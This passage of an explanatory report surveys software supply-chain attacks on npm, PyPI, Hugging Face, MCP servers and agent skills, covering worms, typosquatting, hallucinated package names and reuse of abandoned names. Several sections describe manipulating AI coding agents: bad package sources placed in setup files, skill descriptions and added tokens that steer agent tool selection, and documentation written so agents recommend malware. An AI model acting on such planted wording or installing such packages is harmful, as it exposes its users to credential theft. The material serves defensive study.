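Published counts of the infected packages range from 79 to 868, with figures above 1,300 in some headlines. Most of the disagreement comes from confusing packages with versions. One package can have many infected versions, and ChainDrop republished dozens of old versions of some packages. In StepSecurity's data, the 433 packages in the second wave had about five malicious versions each.

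TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* mislabels versions as packages in its headline, but its text quotes Aikido's total of 868 packages and 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly describes the figure of over 1,300 as package versions. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the same number of versions as Aikido but only 434 packages, exactly half of 868, so Aikido may have counted every package twice. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) includes another pair of counts, from the security company SafeDep.

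| Count | Packages | Versions | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepSecurity, from Likhith | 444 | 2,212 | Malicious releases up to 13:20 UTC on 4 August, including republished old versions |
| SafeDep, verified, from The Hacker News | 79 | 353 | Releases that SafeDep confirmed in the npm registry |
| SafeDep, wider, from The Hacker News | 353 | 442 | Releases that its monitoring linked to the worm |
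| Aikido, from TechRadar | 868 | 1,381 | A running total, possibly with each package counted twice |
| HOL | 434 | 1,381 | The same number of versions, with half as many packages |

The best estimate is that the ChainDrop worm hit somewhat more than 400 npm packages. Microsoft gives more than 400, as does a later analysis by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives more than 430. Counts of the affected versions vary more, partly because the companies stopped counting at different times.

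The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal traffic, not installs of the infected versions. Unit 42 saw the worm running in ten separate environments and found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's method of storing stolen data. None of these figures is a count of victims, but Unit 42's give a better idea of the damage. The real total is probably higher, because they cover only what one company could observe.

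### Who was behind the attacks

Amazon's researchers believe that a single North Korean group attacked typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk together in September 2025, and Axios in March 2026. Security companies call the group by several names, including Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. Others had already blamed it for the Axios attack, but the link to the earlier attacks was new.

AWS holds this view with medium confidence, citing reused code, similar techniques and connections between the servers that controlled the malware. While investigating the Axios attack, the researchers traced an internet domain from 2025 to typo-crypto, a little-used package that they think was a rehearsal. Similar techniques are weak evidence by themselves, because attackers copy one another. The mass email that caught Junon also had little in common with the elaborate deception used on Saayman, though AWS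 calls both social engineering.

The same group may have attacked an AI project directly. On 17 June 2026 an attacker republished 141 packages of Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents, within 45 minutes. Makari's *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* reports that each new version had one extra dependency, a malicious imitation of a date library. Mastra's core package had 918,000 weekly downloads. Microsoft also attributes this attack to Sapphire Sleet, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Links Mastra AI npm Supply Chain Attack*.

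### What AI companies reported

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how an automated job that signed the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The job had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to check that an application comes from OpenAI. With that certificate, an attacker could have made a fake version of ChatGPT look genuine.

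OpenAI concluded from the order of the job's steps that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and required Mac users to update their applications. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software. It blamed its own configuration, which did not fix the exact version of a build component or delay the use of newly published packages.

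Six weeks after the Axios attack, a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud reached OpenAI through TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. This time, malware on two employees' computers accessed some internal source repositories and stole a limited amount of credential material, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories held signing certificates for several operating systems, which the company also had to replace. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the infected package, but the two computers hadn't received them yet.

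After the same worm infected a developer's device, malicious versions of libraries from Mistral, a French AI company, appeared on npm and PyPI on 11 and 12 May and stayed there for a few hours. The npm versions did not work because their script looked for a file that didn't exist. Mistral (2026) reported no effect on its infrastructure. LiteLLM, which had been a victim in March, said it was safe this time because it called Mistral's models directly instead of through the company's library.

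The prominent AI victim of the LiteLLM attack was Mercor, a supplier that recruits experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a breach connected with LiteLLM and said it was one of thousands of affected companies. According to unconfirmed reports, the attackers obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cited WIRED. A laboratory that has not installed LiteLLM can therefore still lose confidential data if one of its suppliers uses it.

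All these companies investigated themselves or hired the investigators, and they could report only what they detected. Their statements establish that the malware reached AI companies, but they are weaker evidence of how much it took and can't show how many other companies failed to detect it.

### Takeovers on model hubs and skill registries

Hugging Face tokens have leaked through public code. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported finding 1,681 working tokens exposed on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of these, 655 had write permission, including 77 that gave write access to an organisation's repositories. The tokens gave access to the accounts behind several well-known model families, including Bloom, Pythia and Meta's Llama 2. Anyone who found the tokens before Lasso could have replaced those models for every user who loaded the latest version. Lasso demonstrated the access but did not report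 that an attacker had used it.

Hugging Face has since made such a leak less damaging. In May 2024 it disclosed that someone might have gained unauthorised access to secrets stored in Spaces, its service for hosting applications. It revoked the tokens among those secrets, abolished tokens that belonged to organisations and encouraged users to switch to tokens with narrower permissions. Later that year it began scanning uploaded files for secrets. A leaked token can still do harm if its owner gave it write permission. Attackers on package registries can also find Hugging Face credentials by chance, as the token in LiteLLM's build job shows.

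No hijack of an established model or skill publisher has become as well known as the attack on Axios. There appear to be few confirmed cases, but that is poor evidence of safety, because such a hijack would be much harder to notice than one on npm. Several companies inspect new npm releases as they appear, and StepSecurity flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. They can also compare a release with the previous one, which in keyv revealed two new files and a few changed lines. Retraining a model, by contrast, may change nearly all its weights, and a list of the differences wouldn't show whether the new behaviour was malicious. A model's owner can also replace the file without announcing a release.

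Attackers may also have had less reason to take over model publishers' accounts. Most of the attackers described here wanted credentials or cryptocurrency, and a package that runs code during installation is a direct way to get them. A model offers no such access unless its weights are in a format that can run code or its repository also contains code.

Package attacks and registry attacks partly overlap for skills, because skills.sh installs them straight from GitHub. ChainDrop stole GitHub credentials and could use them to add files to repositories. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers overwrote the front pages of 182 repositories belonging to Dholakia. If one of those repositories had held a popular skill, they could have rewritten its instructions. Investigators would probably have recorded that as a stolen GitHub account, and it would not have appeared in any count of hijacked skills.

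## How lookalike and invented names capture installs

The attackers who hijacked chalk, Axios and keyv first had to get into someone else's account. An attacker can instead open a new account and publish malware under a name that people or programs will request by mistake. Some of these names are misspellings, some borrow a well-known brand, and some match the private names of a company's internal code. Language models have added another source of names, because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist.

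### Misspelled names

Typosquatting means publishing under a name that people easily mistake for a trusted one. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives the example of loadsh, which imitated lodash, a popular JavaScript library. The install succeeds, so the user sees no error message that would reveal the typo.

For a 2016 master's thesis, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded lookalike packages to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry RubyGems. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that the packages drew 45,334 installs in two weeks. The 2021 survey gives about the same total but spreads it over several months, so the daily rate is uncertain.

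Some wrong package names are widely used. Bagmar and Saraf found tdqm, a misspelling of the progress-bar library tqdm, in over 960 dependency lists on GitHub. Python programs import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as sklearn, and many developers try to install it under that name. The sklearn package on PyPI is only a placeholder that directs users to the real one, yet it had 1.77 million downloads in 30 days.

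The number of malicious lookalikes is harder to estimate. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) searched PyPI for pairs of packages whose names differed by at most three added, removed or changed characters. In 85% of the pairs, the two packages had different owners. Many of those pairs must be innocent, since short names often resemble one another by chance. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 1,200 documented attacks in six years that used confusing package names of any kind.

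### Private names on a public registry

Dependency confusion can capture an install even when the developer types the package name correctly. Suppose a company keeps a package called `acme-billing`, version 1.4, on its own private registry. Its developers use `--extra-index-url` to make pip search that registry as well as PyPI. pip gives both sources equal priority and installs the highest version it finds. If an attacker publishes version 99 of an `acme-billing` package on PyPI, the company's machines will install that one.

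The security researcher Alex Birsan used this method in 2021 to get code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies. An attacker later used it against the AI framework PyTorch by publishing a package named torchtriton, after one of PyTorch's internal components. The package copied SSH keys, which give access to other computers, from the machines of people who installed it. Bagmar and Saraf found the `--extra-index-url` option in over 5,500 README files and 6,900 dependency lists on GitHub. Most of these projects probably have a good reason to use it, so the numbers measure exposure, not attacks.

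Bagmar and Saraf also tested whether AI coding agents notice bad package names and sources. They put a bad name or source in the setup files of small Python projects and asked each agent to install the dependencies. The nine combinations of model and agent program included Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the bad name or source before installing the package.

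| Trap in the project's setup files | Runs caught, all nine combinations |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling (tranformers) | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling with a persuasive explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Missing hyphen or dot (azurecore for azure-core) | 217 of 270 |
| Extra registry offering a fake, higher version of a public package | 55 of 90 |
| Extra registry named only inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 |

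The agents were much better at spotting a wrong spelling than a wrong source, but results varied widely between products. Cursor accounted for 28 of the 53 runs that failed to notice the missing hyphen or dot. Claude Code and Copilot caught the fake higher version in every run, while Codex and Cursor together caught it in 5 of 40. Agents installed a wrongly named package in 91 runs. In 68 of those, they pointed out the problem afterwards, when the package's install code could already have run.

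### Names that language models invent

A model asked to write code may recommend a package that sounds right but doesn't exist. If an attacker registers that name, anyone who later follows the same suggestion will install the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

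Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples generated by 16 models. Some prompts came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. They collected install commands from the answers and also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

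Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if models produce it repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeating a few queries. However, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models.

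*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Invented names made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was no longer an outlier, but the best of the five only matched GPT-4 Turbo's rate from two years earlier. The comparison is loose because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

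All five models invented the same 104 names. Just over half of these were one edit away from a real package's name, so an attacker who registered one might also catch people who mistype the real name. Within roughly six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 distinct invented names, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Others may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers out.

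### How many installs an invented name attracts

tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026) reports that a researcher registered a commonly invented Python name as an empty package, which had over 30,000 downloads in three months, though not every download represents a victim. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido claimed the npm name react-codeshift, which a model had apparently formed from two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a single commit that added 47 AI-written agent skills to a GitHub repository. By the time he claimed it, the name had spread through copying to 237 repositories.

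The react-codeshift package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then between one and four a day. Eriksen says a new npm package gets 60 to 100 downloads at first from mirrors and security scanners, and then normally none. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills' instructions. By that account, real demand for the package was a few installs a day, despite the 237 repositories. The Python package averaged over 300 downloads a day, too many and for too long to be explained by first-day scanning, but one automated build can download the same package many times.

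### Agents that look names up

None of the five models in Churilov's test could consult a registry. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* found that coding agents with web search invented about half as many names as plain models. Cursor did best when it could query live registries, though it still invented a few names. The estimate of half is rough because TrendAI ran the agents by hand on ten tasks, the ones on which the plain models had done worst.

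Small models use registry data less reliably. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) added such data to the prompts of eight open models with at most eight billion parameters. The rate of invented package names fell in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

Checking whether a name exists in the registry also stops working once an attacker registers it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector that first checks whether a package exists on PyPI and then judges its name and metadata. Half of the names it flagged belonged to existing packages that were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, and the first check alone would have passed them all. Registry lookups probably reduce failed installs by a lot, but they offer the least protection against names that attackers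 have already registered.

### A fake OpenAI model

On 7 May 2026, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter was at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. OpenAI had released a model named Privacy Filter, and the fake copied its documentation almost word for word, adding an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the malware and reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is HiddenLayer's account of the attack.

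The repository had reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", on the evidence that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names following one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. It published no similar analysis of the downloads and no count of people who ran the script. The number of victims may be a very small fraction of 244,000, since a user had to run one of the repository's files and the malware did not work on Mac or Linux.

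HiddenLayer linked the fake to six more repositories under another account, anthfu, with names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because the site hosts many converted copies of models, a DeepSeek model in a stranger's account is not suspicious in itself, which makes impostors harder to spot.

### Lookalike MCP servers

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected about 18,000 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and compared the MCP server names in them. Many names were slight variations on others. Differences in letter case, such as HubSpot and hubspot, were by far the most common, and a smaller number looked like true misspellings. The company gives no percentages.

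In Claude Code, a server's name is a label that users can choose, and a separate command or web address determines which server runs. Somebody who misspells the label can still connect to the right server. These variants alone therefore don't prove that users make the errors typosquatting needs, although UpGuard treats them as proof. Nor do they establish UpGuard's later claim that developers are already installing mistyped servers.

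The company's search for borrowed brands is more informative. The company took 43 brand names from verified servers and looked for them among unverified servers in several registries. For every official server, it found 3 to 15 unofficial ones using the same brand, and these made up 10–16% of all servers. Most may be honest, since developers like to build connectors for services they use. But a user who wants HubSpot's own server may have to find it among nine HubSpot servers, all in use.

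At least one attacker has exploited this. SmartLoader, a criminal operation, copied an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, according to UpGuard's summary of research by the security company Straiker. The attackers created five fake GitHub accounts, spent three months making the project look active, and then listed a malicious version in an MCP registry. That version stole passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials. UpGuard's summary doesn't give the number of people who installed it.

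### When a model chooses the tool

Typosquatting relies on a person's mistake, but an agent that selects its own tools chooses largely by their descriptions, which the publishers write. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested how far wording alone can influence that choice.

In one experiment, researchers took 100 skills from ClawHub and made four variants of each by adding one sentence to the description. The sentence either exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to use it, said it was actively maintained, or vouched for its security. They then gave agents a suitable task and a choice between the original and one variant. The two skills did the same thing, so an agent that ignored the added sentence would have picked each about half the time. Across 2,000 trials for each of four models, the agents picked the variant 77.6% of the time. Exaggeration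 and direct instructions worked best.

The experiment measures how agents choose between equally good skills, so the 77.6% figure doesn't measure how often a malicious skill with a boastful description would beat a better one. But in a registry full of near-identical skills, agents must often face such choices.

Before an agent can choose a skill, the registry's search has to show it. Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) to each skill's file, selected to raise its similarity to a search term. On similarity alone, the altered skill reached the top ten in 80% of tests against the 20 leading skills in its category. They also tried a formula modelled on ClawHub's, in which popularity counts as well:

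score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The score counts downloads on a logarithmic scale, which limits how much popularity can protect an established skill. Going from 100 downloads to 1,000 adds about as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Under this formula, altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases.

An article on longform.social describes a campaign in which attackers wrote convincing documentation for a malicious package so that coding agents would recommend it.

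### What rules about names have stopped

Registries can refuse a new name that is too close to an existing one. In August 2017, npm reported malware in crossenv, an imitation of the package cross-env. npm's new naming rules, which *SpellBound* (2020) dates to December 2017, reject a name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation. The rule is narrow, but it covers the kind of lookalike that coding agents missed most often in Bagmar and Saraf's test.

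A broader similarity rule that blocked every name within two edits of a registered one would turn away many honest publishers. PyPI and npm together hold so many packages that 81 of Churilov's 104 shared inventions were that close. Registries therefore need other ways to identify dangerous names. PyPI prohibits certain names and treats some different spellings as the same name. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier list of shared inventions, these measures left 41 open to registration. Churilov gives two counts of the PyPI names on that list, 109 and 121, so over 60% were unavailable to outsiders by either count. A few of those were names of existing packages, which nobody else could have registered even without these measures.

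A registry can also reserve a prefix for one owner. On npm, only the organisation that owns the scope `@ember` can publish names that begin with it. Four of the 16 npm names that all five models invented were in that scope. Those four accounted for 148 of the 209 mentions of the 16 names (71%), and an attacker couldn't have published packages under any of them. Reserved prefixes also prevent dependency confusion if a company owns a scope on the public registry and uses it for its private packages, because outsiders can't publish matching names there.

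Some registries go further and require proof of identity for the prefix. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, asks publishers to prove control of a matching web domain or code-hosting account. The official MCP registry has a similar rule. A stranger can't publish there under HubSpot's domain, but can still register a similar domain or put "hubspot" in the second half of a name. UpGuard found fewer brand lookalikes in the official registry than in the others it searched. But the official registry had only about 1,000 servers then, compared with over 17,000 at MCP.so, so its size may explain the difference just as well as its rules.

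Verified owners help only if someone checks the owner. Anyone could see from the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter that the account was not OpenAI's. Models can also get the owner wrong. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the names of recently popular projects and asked for their GitHub addresses, and the models invented the owner about 92% of the time. The researchers then placed a repository under an invented owner, and six coding assistants each fetched it in 7 to 20 of 20 runs.

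GitHub's own MCP registry avoids most of these problems by listing only official servers from established companies. It had 57 entries when UpGuard examined it. This policy would exclude a volunteer's server, however good it was. Volunteers can list their servers where a registry requires only proof of identity, but that proof is valid only while the publisher keeps the domain or account, and a new owner can later acquire either one.

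## What happens when a maintainer leaves

Maintainers let accounts and domains lapse when they lose interest in a project, change jobs or run out of time. People who still use the project face three risks. Flaws discovered later may go unfixed. The maintainer may hand the project to a successor who turns out to be malicious. Or a stranger may register the abandoned account name or email domain and gain the trust attached to it. Each risk needs its own remedy. For instance, a clear notice that a package will get no more fixes helps users replace it, but doesn't stop anyone from buying an expired domain.

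### Flaws that nobody fixes

Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, studied 28,100 npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had announced that they had stopped maintaining it, for example by archiving the GitHub repository or saying so in the README. They also counted packages with at least two years of regular activity followed abruptly by two years of none. These criteria miss projects that faded gradually without an announcement, so the count of abandoned packages is a minimum.

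By that definition, maintainers abandoned 4,108 of the packages (15%) within six years. These packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars as the rest, so developers could not have avoided them just by choosing popular ones. The researchers estimate that about 78,000 active GitHub projects depended directly on one of them when its maintenance ended. Of the 2,288 such projects they examined, 18% had removed the dependency by September 2023, after 13.5 months on average.

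When an update needed a developer to act, 17% of projects installed routine updates and 44% installed security fixes. The low response to abandonment is partly reasonable, since an abandoned package may work for years. But once somebody finds a flaw in it, there is no fix to install, and replacing a package usually takes longer than updating it.

At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package if its maintainers had announced the end (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This estimate is adjusted for characteristics of the dependent projects such as age, size and activity. Some of the difference may come from how the study measured time. For a silent package, the clock starts at the last commit, when nobody could know it was the last. A maintainer who posts a notice may already have been inactive for a while, which gives users a head start on finding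 a replacement. Still, a notice takes minutes to write, so it is worthwhile even if the true effect is smaller.

Looser definitions give much higher rates. In *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025) counted any library on Maven Central, the Java registry, that had no release in the last two years. Zahan and colleagues used a similar test in their study of npm.

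| Study | Packages covered | What counts as abandoned or inactive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 28,100 widely used npm packages | An announcement, or two silent years after regular activity | 15% over six years |
| Hasan and colleagues | Maven libraries created in 2015–2021, with at least two releases | No release in the last two years | 40–48% by the end of their second year |
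| Zahan and colleagues | 1.49 million npm packages | No change in two years | 58.7% |
| Zahan and colleagues | 14,892 popular npm packages | No change in two years | 38% |

The two looser tests also count finished utilities. Zahan and colleagues' narrower figure is more worrying, because 645 of the popular packages had no maintainer who had updated anything on npm in two years, so there might be nobody left to publish a fix.

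### Abandoned AI tools and models

Nobody can yet apply Miller and colleagues' test for silent abandonment to MCP servers, because it needs four years of history and the protocol is only two years old. Agent skills are even newer. Afsar found that 37.5% of sampled MCP servers never started. This may be a sign of neglect, but a server may also fail to start because a setting or password is missing.

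When a maintainer abandons a server, its flaws can persist in copies of the code. In one early case, the security company Trend Micro reported in June 2025 that Anthropic's example MCP server for the SQLite database let attackers insert their own database commands. Anthropic had archived the server's repository a few weeks earlier and did not plan a fix. By then developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times. The archive notice appeared only on the original, and each owner of a copy had to find and repair the flaw separately.

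In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face and two similar sites, and found that 14.3% used a version of Gradio, a library for building web interfaces, with at least one known flaw that can let an attacker run code. This figure measures missing maintenance better than abandonment, because many active developers also neglect updates. Using a flawed version also doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit a particular application.

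Inactivity is even less informative for models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research which found that most maintenance on Hugging Face involved metadata and other supporting files, and that changes to the weights became relatively less common later in a model's life. Weights left unchanged for three years still work as they did when released. Inactivity mainly matters when the model's repository includes code, which can need ordinary patches, or uses an old file format that can run code on loading. The owner can convert the weights to a safer format, but if the owner has left, programs that load the model by name will keep getting the old file.

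Abandonment matters more when a defect lies in what the model learned. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, contained links to child sexual abuse images. It recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its widely used copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, without giving a public reason. The deletion broke programs that loaded that copy by name but left derivatives untouched. The owners of some derivatives had presumably abandoned them too, so nobody would remove or retrain those models.

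Users may not know that they have inherited such a defect. In a survey described in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 16.0% of model publishers but only 6.3% of model users named hidden or undocumented upstream models as a concern. Publishers also gave more weight than users to whether a model's page names its parent. Without that information, a warning about the parent can't reach the people who run its descendants.

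### Handing a project to a stranger

A maintainer who wants to leave responsibly may look for a successor. Dominic Tarr wrote the JavaScript package event-stream but no longer used it himself by 2018. When a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him and offered to maintain it, Tarr gave that account the right to publish. He had far more packages than he could look after. When Zahan and colleagues later examined his npm account, 62% of its packages were inactive, and the account's packages had more than 30,000 direct dependents.

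In September 2018 the new maintainer added a dependency on flatmap-stream, an obscure package that at first did nothing harmful. Its October release contained encrypted code that activated only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and tried to steal users' money. The code used an outdated decryption function, which triggered a warning in nodemon, a popular developer tool that relied on event-stream. Ayrton Sparling, a computer science student, traced the warning to flatmap-stream and reported it in late November, about six weeks after the malicious version appeared.

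The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, took much longer. The project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid and largely alone. In late 2021 a developer using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year, several other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Investigators suspect these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to approve changes and publish releases.

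In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard service for remote logins. A script needed to activate it was in the release files but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing the database PostgreSQL, noticed SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not their stable releases.

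Tarr gave up control in one step, while Collin stayed and took on a co-maintainer. Checking right9ctrl's short record might have raised doubts, but Jia Tan had more than two years of real contributions. People discovered both attacks through their side effects, not by checking the new maintainer. Other attackers who wrote cleaner code may have gone unnoticed, so the small number of known cases does not show that malicious handovers are rare.

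On Hugging Face, a maintainer can't transfer a model directly to another person's account. According to *Repository Settings*, users can move models to and from organisations in which they have sufficient rights, and must email the company about other transfers. This restriction makes a casual handover like Tarr's slightly harder. It wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, because an organisation can add a new member with write access. Some skill registries allow direct transfers, and users then get their next update from the new owner without being asked to consent again.

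### Buying an expired email domain

An attacker can also take over an abandoned account without persuading anyone. If a maintainer registered on npm with an email address at a personal domain and later let the domain expire, the attacker can buy the domain, recreate the address and request a password reset. npm then sends the reset email to the attacker.

In June 2021, Zahan and colleagues extracted about 93,000 email domains from npm's package data and checked which were for sale. After removing false matches by hand, they found 2,818 maintainer addresses at domains that anyone could buy. Those maintainers owned 8,494 packages. Two-factor login would stop a domain's buyer from taking over the maintainer's account, and some maintainers may have registered on npm with a different address from the one in their packages. Most of the packages were little used, with an average of 2.4 direct dependents,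 but 33 were among the most popular on npm and averaged 11 million downloads a year.

In 2022, an attacker took over ctx, a small Python package, by buying the maintainer's expired domain and resetting the password. The attacker then published versions that copied users' environment variables, which often contain credentials.

PyPI now checks the status of its users' email domains every day. When a domain has expired and is close to being released for sale, PyPI marks the addresses there as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. Mike Fiedler, who works on PyPI's security, reported in August 2025 that PyPI had done this to over 1,800 addresses since early June. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and many of the addresses probably belonged to people who had changed provider. The check also can't detect when an owner sells a domain before it expires.

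The same weakness could affect MCP servers more directly. Someone who buys a publisher's lapsed domain could pass the official registry's ownership check. If the domain also hosts a remote server, existing users' agents will connect to the buyer's software.

### How a deleted account's models change hands

Account names on Hugging Face can lapse too. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, describe how an attacker can use one, with an invented company as their example. The work comes from Unit 42, and the sequence runs as follows:

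1. DentalAI publishes a model, and developers load it in their programs as DentalAI/toothfAIry.
2. Another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the programs keep working.
3. The administrators delete the old DentalAI account, which makes the name available again.
4. An attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a different model named toothfAIry. Hugging Face stops redirecting requests, and the programs load the attacker's files.

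Nothing visibly breaks at any point. If DentalAI had deleted its account without transferring the model, the programs would have failed until the attacker uploaded a replacement, and at least some developers would have noticed. In either case, a program that specifies an exact commit of the original model won't load the attacker's version.

Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that offer catalogues of models, many of them from Hugging Face. In each catalogue, they found models whose original account no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote control of the machine running it. The code worked when they deployed the models on both services. On Vertex AI, it gave them access to a container with limited permissions.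 On Azure AI Foundry, it gave them the endpoint's permissions, which would give an attacker an initial foothold in a customer's cloud environment.

They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names anyone could register. Their article doesn't report any criminals using the method.

Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owner has disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects customers who deploy from the catalogue, but not programs that load models directly from Hugging Face. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face. Neither their article nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a fix by either company.

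Hugging Face still seems to let people reuse the names of deleted accounts. Gu and colleagues describe this as the site's normal behaviour in their 2026 paper, which uses data up to December 2025. The rules for renamed organisations are less clear. In *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on the company's forum, a user with no official role searched the public documentation and could not tell whether an organisation's old name stays reserved.

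Gu and colleagues also found a way to capture the web address of a deleted application without using the former owner's account name. Hugging Face builds these addresses by joining the account and application names with a hyphen. The application iclight-v2 by lllyasviel, one of the most downloaded publishers on the site, therefore had an address beginning `lllyasviel-iclight-v2`. After its deletion, someone could register the account `lllyasviel-iclight`, create an application called `v2` and receive the same address. Any website that still displayed the old application would then show the new one.

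Applications are deleted often enough to make the attack practical. The researchers saw 5,069 deletions in 30 days, about 0.5% of all applications on the site. They found 152 websites with embedded applications, and nine were vulnerable. Their search tool covers only part of the web, so nine is a minimum.

### Retiring names

A registry can prevent most of these captures by never giving a used name to a new owner. GitHub does this only for popular repositories. A deleted account's name becomes available again after 90 days, but whoever takes it can never reuse the name of a repository that people copied more than 100 times in the week before the deletion. Gu and colleagues recommend a similar restriction for model hubs.

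The security company Checkmarx found ways around the rule in 2022 and 2023, which GitHub then closed. A threshold based on one week's traffic also misses a model that only a few hospitals use. A model hub could instead retire every combination of owner and model name that has any downloads. This would inconvenience few honest users, since people rarely need to recreate a stranger's exact model name under the stranger's old account name. Hugging Face would also have to retire the web addresses of applications to protect them, because the attack works even if nobody can reuse the account name.

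PyPI has no such rule. In 2024 the security company JFrog counted about 22,000 deleted projects with substantial past use whose names anyone could register. An attacker who registered one of these names could send malicious code to everyone who still had the package installed and used pip to update it.

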